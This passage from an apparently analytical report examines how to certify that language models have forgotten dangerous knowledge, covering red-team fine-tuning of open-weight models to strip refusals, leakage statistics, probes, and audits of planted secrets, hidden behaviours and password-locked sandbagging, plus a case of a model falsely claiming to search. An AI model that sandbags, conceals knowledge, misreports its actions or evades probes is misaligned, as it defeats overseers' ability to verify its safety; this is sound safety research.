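The nearest equivalent in industry is OpenAI's study of gpt-oss, a model whose weights it published in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, point out that earlier developers had mostly tested whether the released version refused dangerous requests, even though an attacker can retrain it. They assumed an attacker who had expertise in machine learning, specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but who could not build such a model from scratch. Before the release, they played this attacker by training gpt-oss to stop refusing, then to be as capable as possible in biology and in breaking into computer systems.

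The retrained model beat OpenAI's o3 by one point on one of the company's biology tests and scored below it on the others. On hacking tests it never did better than o3. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" risk level, which for biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating known threats. The comparison contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

Wallace and colleagues red-teamed a model with its full weights and a stated attacker, to measure how dangerous someone could make it. They trained it on biology data, including WMDP's own biology and chemistry questions. A real attacker could do the same, so this was a sensible way to estimate harm, but a high score afterwards would not have shown that the knowledge was already in the published weights.

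The study also lacked an equivalent of the reference-model control. In tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit, the retrained gpt-oss scored about 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1, a rival open-weight model with web browsing. The team did not retrain any rival models and acknowledges that it therefore underestimated them. With the same training, R1 might have closed the gap.

In July 2026 the AI company Thinking Machines, which had recently published the weights of two models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, described its approach in *A Safe Path to Open Weights*. It commits the company to robust safety testing, research on separating dangerous capabilities from general intelligence, and staged releases. Staged releases give outsiders time to find weaknesses the company missed. But if outsiders can only query the model in the early stages, they can't try the attacks that worked best against RMU,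 so somebody still has to try those on the full weights before the company publishes them.

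## How strong a statistical bound can testing give?

Suppose an examiner asks a model for the target knowledge 3,000 times and none of the answers reveals it. The examiner can then be 95 per cent confident that the chance of one sampled answer revealing the knowledge (the leakage probability) is below 0.1 per cent. More such answers would lower this limit, though never to zero. The limit applies only to questions like those in the test, which is a serious restriction when an attacker can ask anything.

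### The limit after no leaks

Let *p* be the leakage probability. If the answers are independent, the chance that all *n* of them are clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At a leakage probability of 1 per cent, for example, 300 clean answers in a row would happen only about 5 per cent of the time, so an examiner who sees them has good reason to think that *p* is lower. The 95 per cent upper limit is the value of *p* at which this chance is exactly 5 per cent:

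(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is about 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. The confidence level describes the test, in that a model that leaks more often than the limit would produce *n* clean answers less than 5 per cent of the time.

| Clean answers | Upper limit on leakage | Leaks in a million answers, at the limit | Chance of a leak in 1,000 tries, at the limit |
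|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 | Over 99.9% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 63% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 | 9.5% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 | 1% |

Testing gives the same bound for a model that has completely lost the knowledge as for one that still leaks it occasionally but didn't during the test.

The more facts an examiner tests, the more answers each fact needs. If a model leaked each of 1,000 facts exactly 0.1 per cent of the time, about 50 would show no leak in 3,000 answers by chance. To be 95 per cent confident that all 1,000 leak rates are below 0.1 per cent, the examiner can divide the 5 per cent allowance for error equally among the facts, which leaves 0.005 per cent each. Each fact then needs ln(0.00005)/ln(0.999), or about 9,900, answers without a leak, and the whole test needs about 9.9 million.

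Repeated attempts cause a similar problem. A model that leaks 0.1 per cent of the time has a 5 per cent chance of passing the 3,000-answer test, but a developer who can submit the model 14 times has an even chance of passing at least once.

### The most likely answer can hide a leak

Many unlearning experiments collect only one answer to each question, using greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable next token. Chatbots usually pick tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities. Suppose that after unlearning a model gives "35 pounds" a probability of 60 per cent and the marrow's true weight, "43 pounds", 10 per cent. Greedy decoding produces "35 pounds" every time, but someone who samples ten answers has a 65 per cent chance of seeing the right one at least once.

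Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, measured how much this matters. They sampled 1,024 answers per question and set an upper limit on leakage that also works when some answers leak. If *S* of *n* answers leak, the limit is the value of *p* at which *S* or fewer leaks would occur with probability α, here 1 per cent. Statistical software finds it as a quantile of the beta distribution:

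upper limit = *B*(1 − α; *S* + 1, *n* − *S*)

With no leaks, this becomes 1 − α^(1/*n*), the earlier formula with a different confidence level. For 1,024 clean answers at 99 per cent confidence, the limit is 0.45 per cent.

They applied this to a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter, and counted an answer as a leak if it contained the relevant keyword. With greedy decoding, the unlearning appeared to have worked. With sampling, the upper limit on the leak rate was above 10 per cent for 38 per cent of the questions. Small samples can't explain this, because a question reaches that limit only if about 80 of its 1,024 answers leak. But some of the leaks may have been lucky guesses, and testing a reference model never trained on the books would have shown how many.

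Scholten and colleagues also give a limit for partial leaks, where each answer gets a score between 0 and 1. This limit is much looser because it makes no assumption about how the scores vary. With 1,024 samples, it can't fall below 4.7 per cent even if every answer scores zero.

### How leakage grows with repeated tries

Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, measured what an attacker gains by asking the same question repeatedly. Their measure, leak@k, is the expected score of the most revealing of *k* answers. If a judge marks each answer only as a leak or not, leak@k is the chance that at least one of the *k* answers leaks. They estimated it by sampling 200 answers per question and calculating the share of all possible sets of *k* answers from that sample that include a leak. If 2 of the 200 leak, the result is 1 per cent for one answer, about 10 per cent for ten, and 87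 per cent for 128.

The table gives some of their results for a small Llama model on TOFU, the benchmark about invented authors. A second model judged whether each answer implied the correct one.

| Model | leak@1 | leak@128 |
|---|---|---|
| Original, trained on the facts | 28.8% | 88.6% |
| Unlearned with NPO | 20.6% | 74.5% |
| Retrained without the facts | 16.9% | 62.2% |
| Unlearned with BLUR-NPO | 10.9% | 55.2% |
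| Unlearned with RULE, the team's own method | 0.1% | 4.1% |

Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude that almost all existing methods fail to make models forget. But the retrained model, whose training data excluded the facts, still "leaked" 62 per cent of the time in 128 tries, presumably through guesses and a lenient judge. Only the 12 points by which NPO exceeds that rate are evidence of leftover knowledge. In a test on news articles, one question asked which bus route would replace route 666 to Hel, in Poland. The answer was 669, and a model not trained on the article also gave that answer in one of 64 samples.

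RULE samples the model repeatedly during unlearning and adds any leaked answers to the forget set. The resulting model scores so far below the retrained model that RULE has probably taught it to avoid the right answers, and this avoidance still reveals information about the facts.

The bound also depends on how the model samples. Many systems sample only from the most probable tokens, up to a chosen share of the total probability. When Reisizadeh and colleagues set this share at 20 per cent, leakage on TOFU barely rose with more tries, but rose sharply when they allowed every token. A bound therefore holds only for the sampling settings used in the test, and anyone with the weights can change those settings.

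When a clean model can sometimes guess the answer, as it does 5 per cent of the time for the marrow's weight, the examiner has to compare the unlearned model's leakage rate with the clean model's, which takes many more samples. Suppose the examiner wants to show with 95 per cent confidence that the unlearned model names the weight at most 2 percentage points more often than the clean one, and wants an 80 per cent chance of passing a model that is really clean. This takes about 1,500 answers from each model. Lowering the limit to 0.1 points raises the number to about 590,000 from each.

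### What the limit assumes

The formula assumes that the answers are independent, that the judge recognises every leak, and that the test questions resemble the ones people will ask.

Repeated answers to one prompt are independent if the model samples each one separately, but answers to a mixture of prompts can provide less information than their number suggests. Suppose an examiner writes 300 prompts and samples ten answers to each. If every prompt either always produces a leak or never does, the nine extra answers per prompt add no information. The upper limit on the leak rate is then 3/300, or 1 per cent, instead of the 0.1 per cent that 3,000 independent answers would give.

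Benchmark scores have the same problem. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, a model's performance on the exact questions in a test, from generalised accuracy, its performance on the wider population of similar questions. Generalised accuracy has a larger margin of error because a different selection of questions might have produced a different score. According to NIST's summary of the work, *New Report*, two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy.

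Keller and colleagues tested a generalised linear mixed model on results from 22 language models. The method estimates both question difficulty and model ability, and separates variation between questions from variation between repeated answers to the same question. A certifier could use this to decide whether to write more prompts or sample more answers to each. The method often gives smaller margins of error, but it requires more assumptions about the data. It also treats the questions as a sample from a population of similar ones, and an attacker's prompts may not come from that population.

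If the judge misses some leaks, the limit must be divided by the share it catches, so a limit of 0.1 per cent becomes 0.125 per cent when the judge catches 80 per cent of leaks. False alarms do more damage than missed leaks when the test permits no leaks. If the judge wrongly flags one clean answer in 1,000, a model with none of the target knowledge has only a 5 per cent chance of getting through 3,000 answers, so a person has to check whatever the judge flags. Reisizadeh and colleagues found that an answer can score highly on word overlap by matching most of the expected sentence, even if it gets the fact wrong.

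Making tests match real use is difficult even for a company that can see its own traffic. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI forecast misbehaviour in new models by having them continue real conversations between users and an earlier model. The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for cases where the model used the web browser as a calculator while claiming to search. The team predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations and later measured 35.2, a 21-fold error that they attribute mostly to differences between the simulation and the live system. Rare failures are even harder to forecast, because one that happens once in ten million conversations has less than a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a simulation of a million.

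### When an attacker chooses the prompts

Suppose one prompt in 100,000 always makes a model reveal a secret and the others never do. A random sample of 3,000 prompts would include no such prompt 97 per cent of the time. The examiner would report a limit of 0.1 per cent, which would be correct, since the true average is 0.001 per cent. But an attacker who finds such a prompt will succeed every time. The formula limits only the average success rate over the prompts the examiner samples from, not the rate for the worst prompt.

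It may not take skill to find a prompt that is much more likely to get a harmful answer. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had a language model reword harmful requests in 25 ways, without trying to trick the models that would receive them. Microsoft's Phi-4 had about a one in a million chance of giving a harmful answer when asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, but a 19 per cent chance when asked how xenophobic beliefs could be "most potently spread". Phi-4 has learned to refuse such requests rather than to forget the answers, so the differences between wordings might be smaller after thorough unlearning. Still, a limit on the chance of a harmful answer to one wording clearly can't be assumed to hold for other wordings of the same request.

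A certifier can make the statistics relevant again by counting each attack campaign as one sample. If the target is hard to guess and ten independent teams all fail to extract it, the 95 per cent upper limit on the next team's chance of success is 26 per cent. For that limit to fall below 2 per cent, 149 teams would have to fail. The marrow certificate would be far more expensive to support in this way because the weight is easy to guess. Showing the promised margin of 2 points would take about 1,500 campaigns against each of the two models, which would cost £30 million at £10,000 per campaign.

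Real teams aren't independent either. They read the same papers and try many of the same attacks, so 149 failures may amount to far fewer independent attempts.

### Estimating rarer leaks

Ordinary testing can miss rare behaviour. Angell and colleagues gave 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B. With greedy decoding, the model gave a harmful answer to 1.6 per cent of them, but when they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 per cent. Several methods can measure such rare behaviour with fewer samples.

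Importance sampling can reduce the number of samples needed to estimate how often a model gives harmful answers. The tester alters the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, samples from the altered model, and corrects for the alteration. Suppose a particular harmful answer has a probability of 1 in 10,000 in the original model and 1 in 10 in the altered one. Each time it appears, it counts as a thousandth of a harmful answer. If it appears 50 times in 500 samples, the estimate is 50 × 0.001/500, or 1 in 10,000. In one study, this method generally matched the results of direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, but it requires access to the model's weights.

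*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) applies the same idea to questions, sampling more heavily from the kinds a model tends to get wrong and then correcting for the oversampling. For models that fail between 0.1 and 0.01 per cent of the time, it estimates the failure rate to within about 1 per cent of its value.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of a rare event in stages, using only prompts and the model's answers. If one prompt in ten produces a fairly long answer, one in ten of those produces a very long one, and one in ten of those produces an extremely long one, then extremely long answers occur once in 1,000 prompts. At each stage, the method generates new prompts similar to those that came closest to the rare event. It can estimate a probability with as few as 200 evaluations, but only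 for an artificial set of prompts, and Eshra and colleagues warn against reading the results as rates in real use.

A more ambitious approach predicts failures too rare to have appeared in the test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability *p* that each query produces a harmful answer and convert it to a score, −ln(−ln *p*). Among the riskiest queries, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls roughly linearly as the score rises. The team fits a line to the ten highest scores and extends it to estimate the risk of the worst query in a much larger set.

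Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000, and 86 per cent of their forecasts about dangerous chemical and biological information were within a factor of ten. Across a wider range of tests of the worst query, about a third of the forecasts were too low, which would lead a certifier to underestimate the risk. The method also assumes that later queries come from the same source as the tested ones, but Jones and colleagues acknowledge that real adversaries may adapt their queries to the model.

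These methods are better suited to measuring a leak than to showing there is none. If altering the model's activity never brings out the secret, importance sampling gives an estimate of zero, whether the secret is gone or the alteration was the wrong one. The staged method needs answers that get closer and closer to a leak, but "42 pounds" is no closer to revealing the marrow's weight than "31 pounds" is. The staged method might work better if the secret were a design with many parts.

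### Correcting for what the testers miss

Veterinary authorities face a similar problem when they certify that a region is free of an animal disease, since they can't test every animal and their tests miss some cases. They start by fixing a threshold, called the design prevalence, such as 1 per cent of animals infected. They then test enough animals to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one case if the disease is at that level. In a large population, a perfect test would need 299 animals. If the test detects only a share *Se* of infected animals, which is its sensitivity, the number *n* comes from:

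(1 − 0.01 × *Se*)ⁿ = 0.05

With a sensitivity of 72 per cent, the survey needs 415 animals.

The threshold makes more sense for cattle than for prompts because a contagious disease usually spreads once it enters a herd, so its prevalence is unlikely to stay far below 1 per cent for long. A secret that only one prompt in 100,000 elicits doesn't spread to other prompts. Certifiers can more easily borrow the correction for sensitivity, because they can use positive controls to measure how often testers find knowledge that is present.

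Suppose the testers find 18 of 20 planted facts. Their measured sensitivity is 90 per cent, but 20 is a small sample. If their true sensitivity were only about 72 per cent, they would still find 18 or more about 5 per cent of the time, so 72 per cent is the lower 95 per cent confidence limit. Even if they found all 20, the lower limit would be only 86 per cent.

The same testers examine 300 random facts from a secret archive of 100,000 and find none in the model. With perfect testers, the certifier could say that at most 1 per cent of the archive, or 1,000 facts, remains. Dividing by 0.72 raises this limit to about 1,400. The 1 per cent and the 0.72 each carry a 5 per cent risk of error, so the combined confidence is only 90 per cent. To restore it to 95 per cent, the certifier has to use stricter limits for both, which raises the total to about 1,800 facts.

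The correction matters more when there is only one secret. Suppose the unlearning method fails half the time and clean models always pass. If testers who detect 72 per cent of secrets find nothing, the model still has a 22 per cent chance of holding the secret. That exceeds even the earlier limit of 9 per cent, which applies when a leak is ten times as bad as losing a clean model. To meet the 0.1 per cent limit, the testers must miss no more than about one secret in 1,000. To show that with 95 per cent confidence, they would have to find all of about 3,000 planted facts.

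### Why aircraft engineers don't rely on testing alone

Butler and Finelli reached a similar result at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). Safety-critical flight software might need a failure probability of no more than one in a billion during a ten-hour flight. Software that just met this requirement would fail on average once in 10 billion hours, or more than a million years. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, engineers would wait an average of 114 years to see one failure.

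Butler and Finelli also considered whether engineers could extrapolate from the debugging record, since each repair makes the next failure rarer. For one program, the trend suggested that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. A developer who repairs a model after each successful attack might be tempted to extrapolate the same way.

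They allow that testing could work for a system that rarely receives inputs but can be tested quickly. Language models come closer to this than autopilots do, because a company can generate answers on thousands of machines at once. Three billion clean answers would lower the limit for a given set of prompts to one in a billion, if the judge were good enough.

Attack campaigns are much harder to speed up. AI agents could run thousands of them in parallel at far less than £10,000 each, but agents built on the same model would probably overlook the same attacks. Butler and Finelli raise a related objection to installing several separately written versions of a program in case one fails. The calculation that makes this look safe assumes that the versions fail independently, and confirming this would take an impractical amount of testing.

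## What can an interpretability audit add?

Attack teams that judge a model by its answers may all miss the same leak. An auditor who examines the model's internal workings could still find it, because a model can retain knowledge that no longer appears in its answers. Such a finding is reason enough to refuse a certificate, but an audit that finds nothing is much weaker evidence that the knowledge is absent. Auditors in published trials have often missed secrets that the organisers had planted.

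### What an auditor can examine

With white-box access, an auditor can record the list of numbers that each layer computes for each token. Nobody can read these numbers directly, so auditors need tools to interpret them, such as probes and the logit lens. The logit lens feeds the numbers from a middle layer into the model's last step, skipping the layers in between. This gives the tokens that the model would favour if it stopped at that middle layer. If a model answers "35 pounds", the logit lens might show "43" among the most favoured tokens several layers earlier.

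A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that rewrites each list as a much longer one in which nearly every entry is zero. Each entry, called a feature, tends to respond to one recognisable subject. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections*, looked for features tied to a topic by taking the ratio between how strongly each feature responded to the forget set and to the retain set. When the forget set was WMDP's cybersecurity material, one of the features they used responded to terms about cyber threats.

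An auditor can check whether such a feature still responds after unlearning, and can also amplify it. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) uses amplification as a test: if it restores the lost behaviour, unlearning had only suppressed that behaviour. But features are often too broad to isolate a single secret. A feature for vegetable shows would reveal little about whether the model still holds the number 43. *Neuralyzing the Trace* (2026) found that removing the features that standard methods select damaged knowledge the model was meant to keep almost as much as knowledge it was meant to forget.

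An auditor who has the original model can also look at what unlearning changed. In *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026), researchers gave two models each test item under two conditions and trained probes to tell the conditions apart. The probes' accuracy was 99 per cent before unlearning and 93 to 99 per cent after. At an early layer, the direction that separated the conditions hardly moved. At a late layer, the average reading in one model went from +176 to −171. Unlearning apparently left the early processing alone and reversed its effect near the output.

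### How to train and read a probe

Take again the hundred Nether Wickle shows whose winning weights an engineer has tried to remove. An auditor could proceed as follows:

1. Ask the model for each year's winning weight, and record the numbers that one layer computes at the last token of the question. The model itself does not change.
2. Choose eighty of the years at random and train the probe on them. The probe multiplies each recorded number by a factor and adds up the results to get an estimate in pounds. Training adjusts the factors until the estimates are as close as possible to the true weights.
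3. Apply the finished probe to the other twenty years and count the estimates that round to the right weight.
4. Repeat this for every layer, because a fact may be readable at one layer and not at another.
5. Repeat everything on the original model and on a reference model.

Suppose the probe gets 13 of the 20 right in the original model, 9 in the unlearned model and 1 in the reference model, and that guessing would also get 1 right. The unlearned model evidently still holds a good deal of information about the marrows' weights. If the probe also got 9 right in the reference model, it would have found something other than retained knowledge. Perhaps the marrows grew steadily heavier over the years, and the probe predicted each weight from the date in the question.

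The auditor can also train the probe only on facts that nobody asked to remove. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) does this with artificial sequences, training the probe on those that follow kept rules and testing it on those that follow deleted ones. Because the probe never trains on a deleted rule, a high score can't come from the probe learning that rule. A low score is harder to interpret, because deleted material might survive in a different form from kept material.

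### When the probe learns the answer itself

A probe is a trained network too, so it can memorise. Hewitt and Liang measured how much in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They trained probes to identify parts of speech from the internal activity of ELMo, an early language model. Then they gave every word in the vocabulary a fixed random label, so that "marrow" might always count as a verb, and trained the same kinds of probe to predict those labels. ELMo could not have learned the random labels, so any success in predicting them came from memorising. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between a probe's scores on the two tasks selectivity.

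| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The largest of these probes memorised far better than the others but did no better at the real task. An auditor who reported only its 97.3 per cent accuracy would have had little idea how much of that came from ELMo and how much from the probe's memorising.

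Control tasks remain the usual safeguard, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, describes them as the baseline for judging a probe. But *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions their assumption that the probe alone is responsible for success on random labels, after a method that looked highly selective on other evidence scored 74 per cent on them. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) scores a probe by how compactly it allows the labels to be encoded, which avoids much of the tuning that control tasks need.

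Only the reference model would have exposed the probe that used the trend in marrow weights. Random labels would not have, because the trend is a real pattern rather than a memorised list.

### "Residual knowledge" before and after unlearning

Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, compare the original and unlearned models directly. They give both models the same texts, some from the forget set and some not, and train a linear probe on each model's last hidden layer to say which texts belong to the forget set. They then divide the information about membership into parts:

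I(*Y*; *B*) = unlearned knowledge + residual knowledge

I(*Y*; *U*) = information found only in *U* + residual knowledge

Here *Y* is whether a text belongs to the forget set, *B* is the original model's internal activity and *U* is the unlearned model's. *I* is mutual information, measured in bits. Unlearned knowledge is the information about membership found only in the original model's activity, and residual knowledge is the information found in both models' activity.

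Goel and colleagues estimate the residual part by training the two probes together and penalising them for disagreeing. Whatever the probes can predict while agreeing must be available in both models. If half the texts come from the forget set, there is one bit of uncertainty about whether a given text belongs to it. If the agreeing probes reduce that uncertainty to 0.7 bits, the residual knowledge is 0.3 bits.

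On a Llama model trained on TOFU's invented authors, residual knowledge was 0.41 bits after gradient ascent, 0.26 after NPO and 0.08 after RMU, compared with 0.002 in a model retrained without the forget set. Across three families of models, residual knowledge correlated with the success of two attacks that try to reconstruct forgotten material. The correlations were between 0.60 and 0.71 for an attack that trains the model a little on harmless text, and between 0.45 and 0.56 for one that cancels a pattern in the model's activity. A standard membership test predicted attack success less well in every case. If these are ordinary correlations, residual knowledge accounts for between a fifth and a half of the variation in attack success, which makes it useful for ranking methods but too imprecise to judge a single model.

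The audit also measures something different from what most certificates would promise. Its probe detects whether a question belongs to the forget set, not whether the model still contains the answer. RMU scored lowest for residual knowledge among the five methods tested, yet Łucki and colleagues restored nearly all the biology knowledge that RMU had suppressed in another model. Facts about the invented authors may be easier to remove because the model learned them in a late round of training, or the membership score may miss facts that are still there.

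Goel and colleagues' method gives only a lower limit on the information that remains in a model. A high score is therefore good grounds for failing the model, as they argue, but a low score can't justify passing it. This casts doubt on their suggestion that a score near zero could serve as a certificate.

### How an answer can disappear from the output alone

The team that devised leak@k has since shown mathematically how a model can hold an answer that its output doesn't reveal. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, study the decoder, the last step, which turns the final layer's numbers into a score for each token. Only the differences between scores affect the output, so adding 5 to every score changes nothing. Suppose the final layer stores the answer as a position along some direction. If moving along that direction raises all the scores almost equally,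 the answer hardly affects the output. They prove two limits:

I(*S*; *Z* | *C*) ≤ ε² × Var(μ)

I(*S*; *R*) ≥ ½ log(1 + N(μ)/τ²)

- *S* is the answer, *C* is the text so far, *R* is the final layer's numbers and *Z* is the next token.
- μ is the average position along the direction for a given answer, and Var(μ) is its variance across answers.
- ε limits how unevenly a move of one unit changes the token scores.
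- τ² is the variance of random noise in the position. N(μ) measures how widely μ is spread, and equals the variance if the spread follows a bell curve.

Suppose μ is normally distributed with a variance of 9, the noise has a variance of 1, and ε is 0.01. The next token then reveals at most 0.0013 bits about the answer, while the final layer contains at least 1.66 bits. Unlearning that only reduces ε can lower the limit on what the next token reveals to zero without changing the minimum that the final layer contains.

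The two limits are not quite comparable because only the upper limit takes the question as given. Some of the information inside the model that counts toward the lower limit may therefore come from the question. Anyone who has the ledger can use numbers that identify the year 1911 to find the winning weight, so the lower limit could be high even for a model that never saw the ledger.

Reisizadeh and colleagues used a more powerful kind of probe. They copied each unlearned model's decoder and trained the copy to generate answers from the activations at a chosen layer, using 80 per cent of the forget-set questions for training and the rest for testing. Across TOFU, news articles and WMDP biology, these probes recovered material that the models' own answers no longer contained. One question was in which year Paul O'Grady hosted Elton John's stag party. Three unlearned models answered 2004, 2001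 and 2000, but a probe at layer 28 of each gave the right year, 2005. The probes also recovered a good deal of biology from an RMU model, although Li and colleagues had found that simple probes did little better than chance after RMU.

These probes have the capacity to memorise a lot, as the decoder of the Llama 2 model used for the news articles has about 131 million weights. Testing on held-out questions prevents a probe from repeating answers from its training data, but TOFU has 20 questions about each author, and a probe could use the answers to some to predict others. The study compares unlearned models only with the original, so it can't show how much of the same material a probe would have produced from a model that was never trained on the facts.

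Reisizadeh and colleagues also trained models to defeat the probes. On the news articles, this made the text harder to restore. After a little retraining on part of the forget set, overlap with the original was 26.8 per cent, compared with 39.5 for the best rival method. But the most revealing of 64 sampled answers still scored 80.6 per cent on average, against 96.4 before unlearning. Once developers train against a probe, a good result on it is weaker evidence that the knowledge is gone, so auditors also need probes that the developers have not seen.

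### Information the model cannot use

A probe may also find information that the model cannot use to answer questions. *Auditing Post-Training Unlearning in Diffusion Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns auditors to distinguish a feature that is only associated with a topic from one whose suppression removes the knowledge and little else. Auditors can test for this difference by turning a feature up or down to see whether the model's answers depend on it.

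Information that a model cannot use in its answers may still matter, depending on the attacker. Someone who steals the weights doesn't need the model's answers because they can train their own probe, but they need examples to train it on. A thief who already has most of a weapons archive could use it to read the rest, but this wouldn't work for someone who has none of it. An audit that trains its probe on the target archive therefore gives a worst case, while one that uses only public or retained facts comes closer to showing what an outsider could do.

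### How often auditors find a planted secret

The best measurements of auditors come from exercises in which the organisers know the secret. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three families of models:

- The secret-word models give hints about a word, such as "gold", but never say it.
- The encoded-instruction model obeys a disguised instruction in the prompt, such as to reply in Polish, but does not reveal what the instruction was.
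- The user's-gender models give advice that fits a man or a woman, but deny knowing which the user is.

A smaller language model acted as auditor. It saw one exchange with the model being audited, sometimes along with a tool's output, and guessed the secret. The table gives the auditor's success rate, except for the encoded instruction, where it gives a score out of 100 for the best of five guesses. Guessing the gender at random would be right 50% of the time.

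| What the auditor had | Secret word | Encoded instruction | User's gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary exchange only | 42.1 | 23.7 | 51.8 |
| With the best white-box tool | 85.1 | 48.8 | 85.4 |
| With the same tool on the model before secret training | 29.9 | 27.4 | 50.0 |
| Direct question about the secret only | 1.1 | 13.4 | 50.5 |
| With the best white-box tool | 4.1 | 52.2 | 87.0 |
| With the best black-box method | 7.2 | 96.8 | 97.7 |

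White-box tools helped most with finding the secret word when the model was giving hints, because it had to use the word internally to produce them. When asked for the word directly, the model could refuse without using it, so the tools had little to detect. Black-box methods did best on direct questions. The strongest had the model write the user's next message instead of its own, apparently because its training to keep the word secret applied mainly to its own replies.

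No white-box tool was best in every case. Descriptions of sparse-autoencoder features raised the score for gender from 51.8 to 85.4 but lowered the score for the encoded instruction from 23.7 to 19.9. The same tools gave little or no help in the reference-model control, shown in the third row of the table.

Black-box methods again did better in a larger exercise. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a bias towards Russian interests, in 56 versions of one model. An AI agent investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools, submitting ten guesses each time. It found the behaviour in 35.5 per cent of runs with chat alone, and in 58.0 per cent with a tool that gave the model many varied scraps of text to continue.

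White-box tools raised the detection rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the easiest versions, but lowered it by three or four percentage points on versions trained more strongly to conceal. Sparse autoencoders rarely helped, though in one case they raised the number of successful runs from 1 to 8 out of 16. Sometimes a tool showed the right clue but the agent failed to act on it, so the detection rate depends on both the tool and the auditor.

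People have done no better on a harder task. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025), a UK AI Security Institute study, one team prepared five models. Two performed below their ability on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three had no hidden abilities but had distracting habits, such as using double negatives. A second team spent 160 person-hours on transcripts, prompts and probes and classified one of the five models correctly, wrongly judging that all three harmless ones were underperforming. With 80 more hours and permission to train the models further, it classified two correctly. The probes pointed to one of the underperforming models, but the distracting habits also triggered them.

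Five models are too few for a reliable rate, and a hidden behaviour differs from a leftover fact. The way organisers plant a secret also affects how easy it is to find. In an early draft of their study, Cywiński and colleagues trained the secret-word models without mixing in unrelated conversations, which made white-box tools look unrealistically good. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether results from planted behaviours carry over to ones that arise naturally.

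Even so, the rates are far too low for certification. If unlearning fails half the time and clean models always pass, a model that passes an audit with a 58 per cent detection rate still has a 30 per cent chance of holding the secret.

### Why a probe can fail

A probe can miss knowledge that is present because the auditor asked the wrong question, as with the secret word, or used too simple a probe, as with RMU. A probe may also be unable to find the knowledge in any model. In the study of deceptive behaviour, researchers tried to predict from internal activity which questions the original model would give in on. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, their probe scored at most 0.68 on one model and 0.58 on the other, so they concluded that they couldn't use it to judge whether anything had survived unlearning. A dishonest developer could in principle hide a behaviour from every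 efficient inspection.

Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, build this caution into their verdicts. They trained ten image classifiers without one class of pictures and measured how much the internal activity of these clean models varied. If at least 95 per cent of an unlearned model's comparisons fall outside that range, the verdict is "Detected". If at most 5 per cent do, it is "No signature", and anything in between is "Inconclusive". They state that "No signature" does not certify complete forgetting.

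The test caught models whose outputs suggested complete forgetting. One unlearning method reduced accuracy on the forgotten class to zero, as retraining did. But the model's internal activity on images from that class scored only 0.517 for similarity to the retrained models, where 1 means identical, while a separate retrained model scored 0.800. Training ten reference models is feasible for a small image classifier. For a large language model, a certifier would probably have one at most, and could not easily tell a leftover trace from ordinary variation between training runs.

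### What a standard could require

A standard should have auditors use interpretability to search for evidence against the certificate. If they can extract the target knowledge with a probe clearly better from the unlearned model than from the reference model, the certifier should refuse to sign until someone explains the difference. If no probe shows such a difference, the certifier should give that result only as much weight as the auditors' measured detection rate supports.

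Auditors must measure that rate on positive controls whose planted facts have gone through the same unlearning method. They should commit to specific layers, questions and types of probe before they see the model to be certified. They should also report how the probes score on random labels, and withhold some probes from the developer.

The planted facts would also show whether the audit is worth its cost. Suppose a red team finds 14 of 20 planted facts and the interpretability auditors find 12. If all 12 are among the red team's 14, the audit has added nothing. If the auditors found 5 of the 6 that the red team missed, the two teams together have found 19.

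## Can training records replace tests of the finished model?

Training records can't replace tests of the finished model, but they can support claims about its past that the weights can't. Red teams, statistical tests and probes all examine the finished model, and each can miss a hidden fact. A certifier could use training records to certify either that the target data never entered training or that the developer ran an approved removal procedure afterwards.

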